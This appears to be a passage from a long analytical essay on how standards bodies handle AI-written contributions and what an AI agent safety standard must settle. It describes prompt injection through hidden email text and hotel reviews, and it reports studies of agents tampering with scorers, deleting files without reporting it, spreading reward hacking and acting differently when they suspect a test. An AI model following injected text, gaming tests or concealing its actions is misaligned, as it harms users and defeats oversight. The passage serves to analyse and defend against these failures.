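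Rich Kulawiec proposed a ban on AI, partly because authors cannot know whose work an AI system has copied. He compared the situation to spam, which also began as a small annoyance. A ban would be hard to enforce, though. It would stop Wilton but do little about people willing to lie about using AI.

### Would disclosure help?

Bob Hinden liked the idea of making authors disclose when they had used AI to write a draft, but not an email. Brian Carpenter suggested adding two questions to the submission form, on whether the authors used AI and, if so, whether they personally verified what it produced. Orie Steele wondered whether drafts should list the AI agents that helped write them.

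Levine expected the people whose drafts suffer most from AI to lie about using it, either because their English is too poor to understand the rule or because their employer pays them a bonus for publishing an RFC. Carpenter replied that nobody needs to feel ashamed of ticking a routine box.

Evidence from academic publishing favours Levine. HKUST Library cites a 2025 report that up to 22% of the computer science papers studied showed signs of AI use. Reviewers checked 200 random papers from that set by hand and found that only two disclosed AI use.

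Carpenter's second question is more useful than his first, because the body can punish a false answer. According to CERN Courier (2026), arXiv, where researchers share papers before peer review, can suspend authors for a year if there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check AI output, such as references to papers that do not exist. This is a fair standard, but it mainly catches careless authors, because anyone planning a campaign would check the references first. George Michaelson added that if the IETF wanted to stall or reject a draft over a breach, it would need careful definitions and probably face appeals.

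Disclosing AI use can also hurt the discloser. Someone who admits to using AI for translation may lose readers who skip anything labeled as AI-assisted, while a competitor who says nothing keeps them.

### A reader and a writer disagree

Chong Feng, whose first language is not English, had described using a large language model (LLM), an AI system that generates text, to express ideas on an IETF mailing list. Stephen Farrell of Trinity College Dublin had stopped engaging with the messages. *Dealing with LLMs in IETF Discussions* (Farrell and Feng, 2026), which they wrote together, sets out both positions.

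Farrell mainly complains that people who use AI rarely seem uncertain. They don't ask what somebody meant, perhaps because the software has already supplied a guess and presented it as fact. Their messages are also long and hard to follow, and sometimes arrive faster than anyone could have written them. Readers can't tell whether the sender thought about a message, so Farrell considers it rational to ignore such messages, as they would spam. He stresses that this differs from a Sybil attack because the problem remains even when everyone knows the sender is a real person engaged in IETF work.

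He also concedes that ignoring messages will not work once AI use is common or the signs of it disappear, and that translation could bring in capable engineers who find English difficult.

Feng uses AI to find relevant threads, then reads the original messages and decides what to think before an AI system drafts the English text. Feng checks that the draft matches that view, sometimes over several rounds, before sending it. The drafts repeatedly hedge more than Feng wants to. Feng would not defend somebody who asks AI what position to take and then signs the answer.

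Feng's method is a good answer to the charge that AI users have no views of their own. It also limits volume, because each message still takes a person some time. But readers see only the message, and someone who skips every step except the last could send text that looks the same. Both authors recognise that this hurts responsible users as well as irresponsible ones. They disagree on whether it would be better or worse if AI-written messages became impossible to recognise.

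The tentative recommendations are that participants should form a position before they use AI, describe how they used it, and feel free to ask others about their use without accusing them. The firmest recommendation is that the IETF should develop guidelines, because confidence in email discussions "may evaporate" without them.

### Few rules so far

The IETF had adopted no such guidelines by late August. *The emerging role of AI in governance discussion* (2026), a blog post from APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, describes opinion moving over about two years from a strong presumption against AI to suggestions that careful use may bring a net benefit. *Guidelines for Assignment of RFC Authorship* (Carpenter, 2026) would make authors responsible for anything AI wrote for them, but in June Carpenter still marked disclosure as an open issue. The guidelines would also apply only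 to finished RFCs, while drafts and emails create most of the work.

W3C's *Use of Large Language Models in Standards Work* (2026) goes slightly further, warning that automated arguments can lead to "second-hand burdening", in which other people have to deal with text that nobody wrote with much care. The W3C's Advisory Board has endorsed the note, but the W3C itself and its members have not.

A W3C community group on digital credentials blocks bots from its mailing list. In April its chairs asked members whether to ban AI from the list and how far to allow it in work on specifications. Mahmoud Alkhraishi, writing for the chairs, asked why the community should take the time to read something its sender would not take the time to write. Wyman (2026) replied that asking AI to check a long comment for consistency could be a way of respecting readers. Alkhraishi's objection holds for some messages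 and Wyman's reply for others, but a chair who sees only the finished text can't easily tell which is which.

### Checking who sent a message

An identity check would stop one Latchwell employee from posting as forty people, but not forty real employees from posting text that AI wrote for them. It can also miss impostors. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received millions of fake comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, many in the names of real people who had not sent them. Checking only that each name belonged to a real person would have let those comments through, though sending a confirmation to the person named could have caught many of them.

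That flood didn't need modern AI, because a campaign can fill a docket with template comments, though these are easy to recognise. In 2025 campaigners used AI to help produce comments to a California air regulator. A campaign like this can have real supporters and give each one different wording, so checking names and searching for duplicates would find nothing wrong.

SocArXiv, a server for social science papers, required submitters to link an account with ORCID, a registry that gives researchers a personal identifier. In November 2025 it also stopped accepting most papers about AI for about three months. Its director says the pause was meant to ease the pressure on moderators and allow time to write a policy (Cohen, 2026). The pause also turned away honest researchers writing about AI.

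Strict identity checks would harm some of the people a standards group most needs to hear from. An engineer who knows of a flaw in their employer's lock might report it only under a pseudonym.

### Two papers a month

arXiv chose to limit how much each person may send. According to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, it received 9,869 papers in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The first doubling took eight years and the second took two. The September papers also generated almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five submissions. From 1 October, each submitter may send only two papers a month, a rule arXiv calls a stopgap.

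Submissions rose despite the limit. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 in October, up 4.4% from September, compared with average growth of about 2.8% a month over the previous two years. One month is weak evidence, and the total might have been higher without the limit. But a limit per person does not cap the total, since about 21,000 people submitting two papers each are enough to match October's figure.

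The rule is also easy to get around. The blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out that it applies only to the person who submits a paper, so members of a large collaboration can take turns. Ten co-authors could submit twenty papers a month between them, while someone working alone can submit two. Avasthi (2026) objects that the limit restricts science to what volunteers can moderate and holds back people who use AI and automation to do real research quickly. Rejected papers also count towards the limit. These complaints are fair, but the volunteers' time is limited whether or not arXiv restricts submissions.

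A limit could work better in a standards group, especially with an identity check. If the lock group allowed each person five messages during a last call, Latchwell's forty salespeople could send at most 200. Reading them would take 17 hours instead of 83, and Latchwell would have to recruit more people to send more. However, the draft's editor has to answer everyone and would reach the limit on the first morning, so the group would have to exempt the editor. It would probably also have to exempt anyone replying to a direct question, and senders could easily use AI-written messages to provoke such questions.

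### Relying on reputation

Readers can also give priority to people they know. Levine reports that some arXiv categories accept papers only from people who have submitted good ones before or are recommended by someone who has. This works well against large numbers of strangers, but it gives insiders the advantage that the TLS chairs gave them in the ML-KEM dispute. It can also shut out somebody who has a legitimate point but lacks the reputation to make it, a problem described in a message that Gropper quoted on a W3C mailing list.

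AI may also make a reputation easier to build. According to Nottingham's slides, old signs of commitment, such as the effort of writing a draft or taking part on a mailing list, now count for less. Latchwell could have AI write a year of competent reviews under one employee's name, then use that employee's standing when the pairing method comes up for a decision.

Meetings provide some protection. Farrell and Feng record a suggestion that live meetings and the IETF's slow pace make it easier to spot people who rely on AI. An employee who cannot explain in person a review they submitted last month will soon look suspicious. But a good engineer who writes English with help and struggles to speak it might look suspicious too, and many people cannot attend meetings at all.

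### Can AI do the reading?

AI can reduce the effort of reading contributions as well as writing them. Nottingham has built a tool, ietf-llm, that collects IETF mailing lists, drafts and meeting records so that an AI system can answer questions about them. A participant can ask, for example, which objections a proposal is likely to meet. A similar tool could sort a thousand messages by argument and show the chair one example of each argument, much as a moderator at 3GPP turns twelve company papers into one summary.

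This would be very effective against templates, even reworded ones, and would save honest participants from reading the same complaint fifty times. But the tool might group different objections together. Latchwell could exploit this by sending three hundred vague complaints about recorded signals, so that the tool groups the one precise description of the replay attack with them. The chair would then see a vague example and dismiss the whole group.

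Farrell and Feng describe a more direct attack. An email can contain both a plain and a formatted version, and a sender could hide instructions to AI systems in the formatted one. The public archive might not display them, so a person checking it later would see nothing unusual. The W3C note raises a related concern about meeting minutes, where AI may attribute a statement to the wrong person or favour one side.

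The chair could publish how the tool grouped the objections and let people say when theirs was misplaced. That would help an attentive engineer with a real point, but AI could contest the placement of Latchwell's messages just as easily. People who cannot pay for good tools would also be at a disadvantage if everyone else came to rely on them.

### A thousand different objections

Resnick's rule works well against duplicates because a group has to answer each objection only once, however many people raise it. The work depends on how many messages arrive and how many different objections they contain. The table assumes 1,000 messages, five minutes to read each one, and an hour to examine and answer each new objection. The last column assumes a tool that groups duplicates perfectly, so the chair reads only one message per objection.

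| Different objections | Reading everything | Answering | Total | Total with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83 hours | 5 hours | 88 hours | 5 hours |
| 200 | 83 hours | 200 hours | 283 hours | 217 hours |
| 1,000 | 83 hours | 1,000 hours | 1,083 hours | 1,083 hours |

The tool removes nearly all the extra work when there are five objections, but none of it when there are a thousand. The group then needs 27 forty-hour weeks to answer messages that Latchwell took ten minutes to request. The sender can also challenge each answer with almost no effort.

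Bradner's grounds for setting input aside do not cover new objections to the current draft, so a working group cannot use them to avoid answering one. The messages are designed to be plausible, so somebody has to examine each one to find out whether it is wrong, even if answering an obviously wrong objection may take less than an hour.

Some of the AI-written messages may also be right. Carpenter gave the example of asking AI to search a protocol for race conditions, which are faults that depend on the order of events. A group that deletes everything AI wrote could delete the warning about the replay attack. Sampling would not solve this either. If one message in a thousand contains the warning and the chair reads fifty at random, the chance of finding it is 5%.

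The group could also use AI to draft its answers. This would save considerable work, but someone would still have to check the answers, or the group could dismiss a real flaw because of a convincing but wrong reply. Farrell and Feng warn that a discussion conducted mainly by AI tools is likely to produce gibberish.

A better option is to ask objectors for evidence that a computer can check. Nottingham's slides quote Jon Peterson, who thinks AI-assisted participation threatens both rough consensus and running code. It does threaten running code, because AI can now write implementations, and the effort behind one no longer shows that anybody cares about the design. But a group can still run the code. If each objector had to supply a program that demonstrates the fault on a test lock, a server could try a thousand of them overnight, and the program for the replay attack would stand out because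 it would open the lock.

This would require the group to maintain a safe test system, and it works only for faults that a program can demonstrate. A blind user who cannot operate the touchscreen would have no program to submit, and neither would someone who thinks the lock should not record who comes home and when.

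## What must an AI agent safety standard settle, and why is that harder to test than a protocol?

People can settle the argument about the replay attack with a server, because the test lock either opens or stays shut. Much of what a safety standard for AI agents has to cover can't be tested that way.

### A trip to Lisbon

Suppose Amina asks an AI agent to book her a flight to Lisbon and a hotel there. The agent compares fares, deals with the airline's own agent and pays with her card. In *Framework, Use Cases and Requirements for AI Agent Protocols*, an individual proposal to the IETF, Rosenberg and Jennings (2026) use a similar example to work out what agents need from standards.

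The companies involved have to know which agent is acting and for whom. Many agents sign in to a company's systems with a service account that can act for any customer, so one mistake could change a stranger's booking. Rosenberg and Jennings prefer a digital pass, called a token, that covers only the customer the agent is serving. The token would also record how Amina had proved her identity. A company could then demand stronger proof, such as a one-time code, before an action that costs money.

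Amina also has to decide what the agent may do. She might let it look up her trips but not book any, or change a reservation but not delete it. She can set the second limit only if the airline offers a permission that excludes deletion. Rosenberg and Jennings also want airlines to describe each permission in plain language, so the agent can explain to Amina what she is about to grant.

If she withdraws her permission, the withdrawal must reach the airline, the hotel and any other agent that her agent passed the permission to. A standard would have to set a time limit for this and specify what happens if her agent has already booked the flight but not the hotel.

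If the agent books the wrong hotel, Amina needs a log of what it did, which permission it used and what she approved. Software that the agent cannot alter should keep this log. Since the log would contain her travel plans, the standard should also limit who can read it and for how long.

The agent will read text written by strangers, some of which may be hostile. A hotel review could include hidden instructions to book the most expensive suite. This is prompt injection, the attack Farrell and Feng worried about in emails. Someone else's agent could also try it in conversation. A narrow token limits the damage, because hidden text can't make the agent cancel a flight if the airline refuses cancellations under that token.

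Finally, some actions need a person's approval. Rosenberg and Jennings point out that an agent that looks up a flight to York instead of New York is annoying, but one that books it does real harm. They would have the airline mark which operations need confirmation. Ordinary software, not the language model, would then show Amina the details and wait for her answer. They call this a "100% guarantee" that the system does what the user wants, which is too strong, because Amina may approve the wrong date without reading it, especially if she has already approved nine harmless requests. IETF's *Agentic AI communications* (2026), a blog post about a similar restaurant booking, asks whether standards might cause "prompt fatigue" among users.

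### Three kinds of standard

These requirements belong to different kinds of standard, which different organisations often write.

| Kind of standard | What it would settle for Amina | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Interoperability | How her agent asks the airline's agent for a fare, and how either ends the conversation | Connect two independently written programs and try to book |
| Security | What her token allows, how she withdraws it, and who can read or change the log | Analyse the design and attack it |
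| Behaviour and risk management | Whether the agent respects her budget and admits its mistakes, and what its developer does before release and after an incident | Run many trials, inspect records and judge the results |

The best-known agent protocols, Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) and Google's Agent2Agent (A2A), mainly concern interoperability. MCP connects agents to tools, and A2A connects them to each other. An agent could follow both perfectly and still book a hotel that Amina can't afford. Interoperability and security standards overlap, since a protocol has to carry the token that a security standard describes. Still, a buyer who sees that an agent complies with "the standard" should ask what kind of standard it is.

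### What running code can settle

If the airline's program cannot read a request from Amina's agent, engineers can reproduce the failure and check the specification to see which program is wrong. Arguments about the message format therefore usually end with a fact that both sides accept.

Running code was an incomplete test even for protocols, and it did not expose the weakness in Dual EC. But cryptographers could at least define precisely what an attacker should be unable to do, and then try to do it.

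An agent's conduct is harder to test than a protocol's. The same request may lead to different actions on different days, and the right action depends on circumstances that no specification can list in full. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that developers "cannot yet guarantee" that agents will always behave as intended. A standard therefore has to accept some rate of failure, and no experiment can determine what that rate should be, because it depends on how much harm the failures do and who suffers it.

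This makes coordinated volume more dangerous. Under Resnick's rule, the chair checks whether the group has answered each objection. The group can answer an objection that a message is ambiguous by making the message clearer, but it can answer an objection that a 5% failure rate is too high only by giving reasons to tolerate it. The chair then has to decide whether those reasons are good enough, and will be tempted to look at how many people accept them.

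### The same cheating at 0.8% and 62.8%

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published test results that show how much agents differ. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the software that scores the work and crossing boundaries the agent should respect, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). One agent, asked to free up space in shared storage, deleted a file that another team was still using and did not report it.

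OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. Amina's travel company could replace one model with the other without changing any message to the airline. A pass mark would therefore have to apply to a particular version of a model, together with the tools and instructions that the company gives it. If the company later changed the model, the travel agent would need to be tested again.

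The spread also supports having a pass mark, since even a crude one would separate these two models. Models that score between them are harder to judge. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, but Faisal reports an uncertainty interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. With a 5% pass mark, the model would pass on its measured score but fail if the standard required the whole interval to be below the limit.

More trials would narrow the interval, but low rates take many trials to confirm. If an agent cheats in 1% of runs, the chance that *n* independent runs show no cheating is 0.99 to the power *n*. That chance first falls below 5% at 299 runs. To rule out a rate of one in a thousand with the same confidence, a tester needs 2,995 runs with no cheating.

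An average can also hide a serious failure. Gray Swan averages the results of 25 scenarios, so an agent that cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the others would score 0.8%. That score would not reassure Amina if the one scenario involved paying with somebody else's card. Models that do well on one danger may also do badly on another. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest against prompt injection, but they cheated more often than the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

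How a standard defines the rate of cheating matters as much as the limit it sets. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on a set of cybersecurity tasks and found cheating in 37.1% of passes. Since the models passed 41.5% of the time on average, this was about 15% of all runs, the figure a developer would understandably prefer to publish. Earlier audits of the same benchmark had found cheating in 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful runs, though partly with different models. Strict instructions not to cheat also reduced the tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, so a standard would have to specify the wording of the instructions too.

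Counts of cheating also depend on how well it is detected. NIST describes its figures as detections by its current tool and not "an absolute claim" about any model. The UK government's AI Security Institute, AISI, treats its counts as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases. A limit on detected cheating could therefore favour the developer with the weakest detector, unless everyone has to use the same one.

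Even an agent that passes alone may behave differently with other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. These agents shared a record of each other's work, which Amina's agent and the airline's might not do, so the figure may not carry over to a booking. But the result is a good reason to test agents together as well as separately.

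### When the model suspects a test

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) appeared in the same week as Gray Swan's results. In 96% of runs in one test before release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings.

The figure means that the test provided very little evidence of how the model acts when it does not consider whether it is being tested. It does not show that suspecting a test made the model behave better. A pass is useful only if behavior during the test predicts behavior afterwards, and a standards group would have to check that separately.

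Evidence is mixed on whether AI agents behave differently when told they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a tentative experiment that added one line to a task, stating that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Cheating by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 34% to 7%. If a standard allowed a cheating rate of up to 10%, the model would have passed with that line and failed without it. The previous version's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%.

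But tests don't always make a model look safer than it is in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared safety tests with similar situations in real use at OpenAI and found that all six models studied did worse in the tests. Telling an agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed its score substantially. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the score in opposite directions. A standards group therefore can't correct for a model's suspicion that it is being tested by subtracting a few points from every score.

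It could require testers to report results with and without such cues, and require developers to compare those results with real use. Developers do not always publish enough for this. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that awareness of a test shaped some choice in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. Anthropic gave little indication of whether this awareness made those choices better or worse.

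### Who holds the evidence?

In the ML-KEM dispute, Kobeissi could update a formal model of TLS without anyone's permission, and others could check his work. Agent safety is harder to test this way because most evidence about how agents behave in real use belongs to the few companies that run them.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows the scale of these private records. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. While preparing material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, it discovered a fourth case in a set of transcripts it had missed. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The search was thorough, but no outsider on a standards committee could have repeated it.

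Outside reviewers have had limited access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three METR staff, based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The reviewers expect different terms in future. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they could examine. OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data after they pointed out gaps.

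These arrangements are much better than none. But in a standards group, a developer's delegate could still answer an objection with figures that nobody else can check. The experts who opposed Simon and Speck had a similar problem with the NSA, but they could at least study the ciphers.

### A new model before the ballot closes

Gray Swan's tracker lists reports on five models from OpenAI and Google dated between 10 and 18 November 2026. The main ballot on an ISO/IEC draft takes 12 weeks, so a committee could choose a pass mark using one generation of models and publish it after companies have moved to the next.

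Protocols cope with this fairly well, because a new program can use an old message format. Knowledge about model behaviour goes out of date faster. peralice reported that models often keep cheating even when they are obviously in a test, and Fable 5.2 provided a counterexample four days later. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

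Publishing the test can also invalidate it, because the test items may end up in models' training data. Gray Swan keeps its items private for this reason, but standards bodies rely on openness for their legitimacy. A standard could publish the method and let an independent laboratory keep the items secret. Companies that failed would then have to trust the laboratory without seeing the items, and would probably appeal.

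### What can partly replace a sharp test

Some of Amina's protections do have clear pass-or-fail tests. A tester can try to cancel a flight with a token that does not permit cancellation, then withdraw the token and try to make a booking. The airline's software should refuse both requests every time, no matter which model sends them. Standards groups should put as many limits as they can into this ordinary software, where they can still settle arguments by testing running code.

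For the rest, a standard can regulate the developer's process. It could require the travel company to repeat its tests whenever the model changes, suspend bookings after a serious failure and tell affected customers. An auditor can check whether the company did these things, and the rules remain useful when a new model arrives. But a company could follow every step and still accept far too much risk, so a process standard works best alongside a minimum performance requirement.

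Incident data can reveal failures that tests miss. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving. Its automated classifier rated 121 of them severe and almost four-fifths negligible or minor. According to the site, these are reports, not verified events. They also can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody knows how many tasks the agents completed without trouble. A competitor could easily flood such a collection with invented complaints, which is another reason for tamper-proof logs.

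Outside testers can help examine evidence that only developers hold. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) describes independent evaluators who work inside a developer and test its safety claims. They can compare test results with real use, which a committee cannot do from published scores. Outside testers' independence still needs checking. Faisal says that Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers. A standard that relies on outside testers should therefore require them to disclose who pays them, as the IEEE required of the consultants in 802.20.

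## How resistant are the open efforts to standardise AI agents?

On 23 July 2026, 368 people signed in to a two-hour IETF session in Vienna on whether to create a working group, agentproto, for communication between AI agents. The session was a BoF (short for "birds of a feather"), which the IETF uses to test interest before its leadership decides on a charter, the document that sets what a working group may work on. The proposed group would mostly write interoperability standards, so participants could settle many of its arguments with running code.

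*Agent Communication Protocols* (Krishnan, 2026) requested the session in May and listed nine proponents. Three work for Huawei, two for Cisco, and one each for Alibaba, China Mobile, Nokia and Five9, which sells call-centre software. The proponents wanted a session protocol, which would hold a long exchange together while agents pass text, voice and files to each other, and a framework explaining how that protocol fits with existing ones for identity and permission. In their example, which is close to Amina's trip, a traveller tells an agent to cancel the hotel but keep the flight, and the instruction has to reach every other agent involved.

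### What the room wanted

The chairs asked for a show of hands on eight questions, including these seven.

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the problem well understood, solvable and useful to solve? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
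| Should the IETF form a group, with a charter based on this draft? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Are you willing to write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Are you willing to implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

None of these results was binding. According to the IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026), the chairs still had to confirm any consensus on the mailing list, as they would after a hum. Co-chair Orie Steele disclosed that he compiled these draft minutes with Anthropic's Claude, partly from the notes of two human note-takers.

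About three-quarters of those who took a side wanted a group, and about three-quarters rejected its scope. If everyone who answered the scope question also answered the question about forming a group, at least 68 people wanted the group but thought its scope was wrong. Some may have meant only that the scope was incomplete, a distinction Laurent Ciavaglia of Nokia raised at the end.

The proponents' employers do not appear to have created the majority by sending their own staff. The IETF's attendance list shows 77 people from these companies, about a fifth of the total: 31 from Huawei, 18 from Cisco, 16 from China Mobile, nine from Nokia, two from Alibaba and one from Five9. Nobody outside the system can see how each person answered, but even if all 77 supported the group, the count without them would still be 77 to 51, or 60% in favour. This test is weaker than the recount in Sweden because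 many people gave no affiliation.

The vote on scope is better evidence that no company packed the room to get its charter approved. Only 38 people called the scope correct, so at least 39 of the 77 did not support the text their own colleagues had presented.

Cisco employees also disagreed openly with one another. Two are proponents, but Richard Barnes suggested that the problem belonged in applications and not in a protocol, and Eliot Lear called frameworks a risk. Charles Eckel, the area director responsible for the proposal, works for Cisco too. That is a good reason for the IETF to explain its decision on the charter in writing, though it isn't evidence of favouritism.

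### What 137 reviewers and 42 implementers can show

The number of people willing to help fell from 137 on the question about drafts to 42 on the question about implementing, partly because of how the chairs asked. The question about implementing wasn't on the slides, and only 110 people answered it, compared with 194 for the one about drafts. Among those who said yes or no, the share willing to help fell from 89% to 60%. That is a large drop, but much smaller than the fall in raw numbers, which made it look as if people in the room wanted a standard that somebody else would build.

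People can also have good-faith reasons to review a protocol without implementing it. The attendance list includes people from Ofcom, the British communications regulator, and Consumers International, neither of which has a product that could use the protocol. Engineers can offer a few evenings of reading, but they usually can't commit their employers to building something. The protocol also hadn't been written yet when people were expected to promise to implement it.

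The gap suggests that the group would have more people producing and commenting on text than testing it. That would leave it more exposed to flooding, because a working program can settle an argument that might otherwise take fifty messages. The gap doesn't show that the other 95 were insincere or that anyone had sent them.

Forty-two implementers would be plenty, since two independent programs are often enough to expose an ambiguous paragraph. Who they are matters more, because the protocol could spread quickly if the developers of the most widely used agents adopt it. Otherwise, the group could finish a standard that few agents use. Two people at the session listed Anthropic as their affiliation and one listed OpenAI.

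There was already reason to doubt that MCP would need the proposed IETF layer. Maxwell Gerber of Twilio pointed out at the meeting that the next version of MCP, dated 28 July, five days later, would remove sessions from the protocol. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* describes the stateless design as one of that version's three most important changes. Santosh Pallagatti of Zscaler asked why the MCP and A2A communities would rebuild their protocols on an IETF layer when both already handled sessions and context at scale. Supporters replied that the proposed layer sits lower down and that MCP's difficulties with sessions showed the need for it. Dapeng Liu of Alibaba added that someone from MCP had proposed a change to the charter, which he took as a sign of willingness to cooperate.

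### The behaviour that the charter leaves out

The draft charter in the IETF's slides, *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* (2026), puts "AI agent behavioral security" out of scope, along with any standard for how agents behave, decide or plan. The group would not try to stop a model from hallucinating, but it could limit the damage, for example by having the protocol prompt the user to confirm an action.

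The group could therefore standardise the message Amina's agent sends to ask her to approve a hotel, but not a limit on how often the agent may pick one she can't afford. This division is sensible because the IETF has long experience with messages and permissions but no agreed test for an agent's judgement.

Altanai Bisht of Cisco's Meraki business objected to excluding the subject entirely. Bisht did not expect the group to solve deepfakes, but wanted the protocol to carry audit signals that would help applications detect misuse such as fake calls. In reply to the wider discussion, Suresh Krishnan of Cisco said that the IETF's OAuth group should deal with what an agent is authorised to do. That would not cover an agent that misuses a permission it properly holds.

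Naveed Ihsanullah of Identity Digital raised a related problem. The charter promises that people will be able to audit what an agent did, but sessions end and credentials expire. An audit is of little use if nobody can tell afterwards who was responsible for the agent. Ihsanullah asked whether the group would treat lasting ownership as one of the missing pieces or assume that someone else had covered it.

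Clear exclusions also make flooding much less effective, because an IETF chair may set aside input that falls outside the charter. But the same exclusions would let a chair set aside Bisht's objection without examining it. A charter that excluded models' judgement but explicitly included audit signals would avoid most of this problem.

The proposed framework, by contrast, is too open-ended and leaves room for an unlimited number of documents. The draft charter calls it an "evolving work item" that the group would extend until it had incorporated every core module. Stephen Farrell of Trinity College Dublin suggested dropping the framework, and Brian Trammell of Google wanted a smaller scope built around the fewest new parts that agents need.

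Other IETF work on AI is narrower. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, describes one group that lets publishers state how AI systems may use their content and another that helps websites verify automated visitors. The first group leaves enforcement and crawler authentication to others, so a chair there can recognise an irrelevant message fairly quickly.

### Did the IETF create the group?

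The Vienna session ended with plans for a new mailing list and a revised charter. When the IETF next met, in San Francisco from 14 to 20 November, its programme included a separate session on auditing. The agenda for that session listed agentproto as related work, next to established groups such as OAuth, but did not give its status. The listing therefore does not establish whether agentproto had been approved as a working group or was still waiting for its charter.

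The auditing session took up part of what Bisht and Ihsanullah had asked for. Its agenda distinguished logging from auditing and included a use case for ordinary users, presented by Jonathan Rosenberg of Five9, one of agentproto's proponents.

Rosenberg and Jennings published the first version of their proposal in May 2025. Eighteen months is a long time in the AI industry, but nothing suggests that an organised campaign caused the delay. Participants in Vienna had rejected the scope, and rewriting it takes time.

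### Eleven drafts and 311 pages

In early July, the document list for the IETF's proposed *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* group contained twelve related drafts. One had replaced another, leaving eleven current drafts totalling 311 pages. Three date from 2 March and one from 22 May. The other seven, 210 pages in all, appeared or were updated between 23 June and 6 July.

A burst like this is normal before an IETF meeting, because authors want to submit their drafts in time for the discussion. Two Cisco engineers, Cullen Jennings and Suhas Nandakumar, are the lead authors of four of the eleven drafts, and Rosenberg is the lead author of a fifth. By contrast, *Security Principal and Verifier Binding for Agent Communication Protocols* (Bu, 2026) lists no organisation.

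Not all eleven drafts compete with each other. Some describe use cases or identity, and several explain how to carry agent traffic over Media over QUIC, an IETF protocol for live audio and video. Two of Jennings's drafts have the same title and probably contain much of the same text. Anyone comparing the drafts still has to read enough of each to learn which ones compete or overlap.

The list also covers only one proposed group. It does not include another agent protocol, by Hood (2026), which went from version 04 in April to version 08 in May. To keep up with that one draft, a reviewer would have had to check four new versions in about six weeks.

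The drafts on the list average 28 pages. If a quarter of the 137 volunteers each wrote one of that length, the group would receive almost 1,000 more pages. This could happen without an organised campaign, and most of the authors would mean well. A bloc that wanted to slow the group could then add twenty AI-written drafts without looking unusual.

### Who can change MCP and A2A?

Far fewer people make decisions for the two best-known agent protocols. Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. *[A2A 알아보기 1편] A2A 프로토콜* (2026), a Korean introduction to the protocol, reports that a technical steering committee of representatives from AWS, Cisco, Google, IBM Research, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow manages A2A. The specification went from version 0.1.0 in 2025 to 1.0.0 in March 2026.

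MCP belongs to the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation launched in December 2025. Companies join at platinum, gold or silver level, and the first platinum members included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The foundation's governing board handles the budget and admits new projects, but each project makes its own technical decisions.

Under the rules that MCP had when it joined, technical roles belong to individuals, not their employers. Anyone may propose a change to the specification, but a maintainer must sponsor it. A small group of core maintainers then decides whether to accept it. The lead maintainers, a role that went to MCP's creators at Anthropic, can veto the decision.

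Forty new members would achieve very little in either project. Paying for a foundation membership doesn't buy a vote on MCP's specification, and a company outside A2A's eight-company committee has to persuade enough of its members, which means five if the committee decides by simple majority.

Maintainers' control over proposals protects these projects well against crowds but poorly against capture. A maintainer can close a weak proposal in a minute, while an IETF group has to answer the objection behind it. But an outsider who finds a real flaw has no comparable right to an answer from the maintainers. The projects publish their work openly, so the outsider could at least show other people the flaw and the maintainers' response.

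### The W3C's open groups

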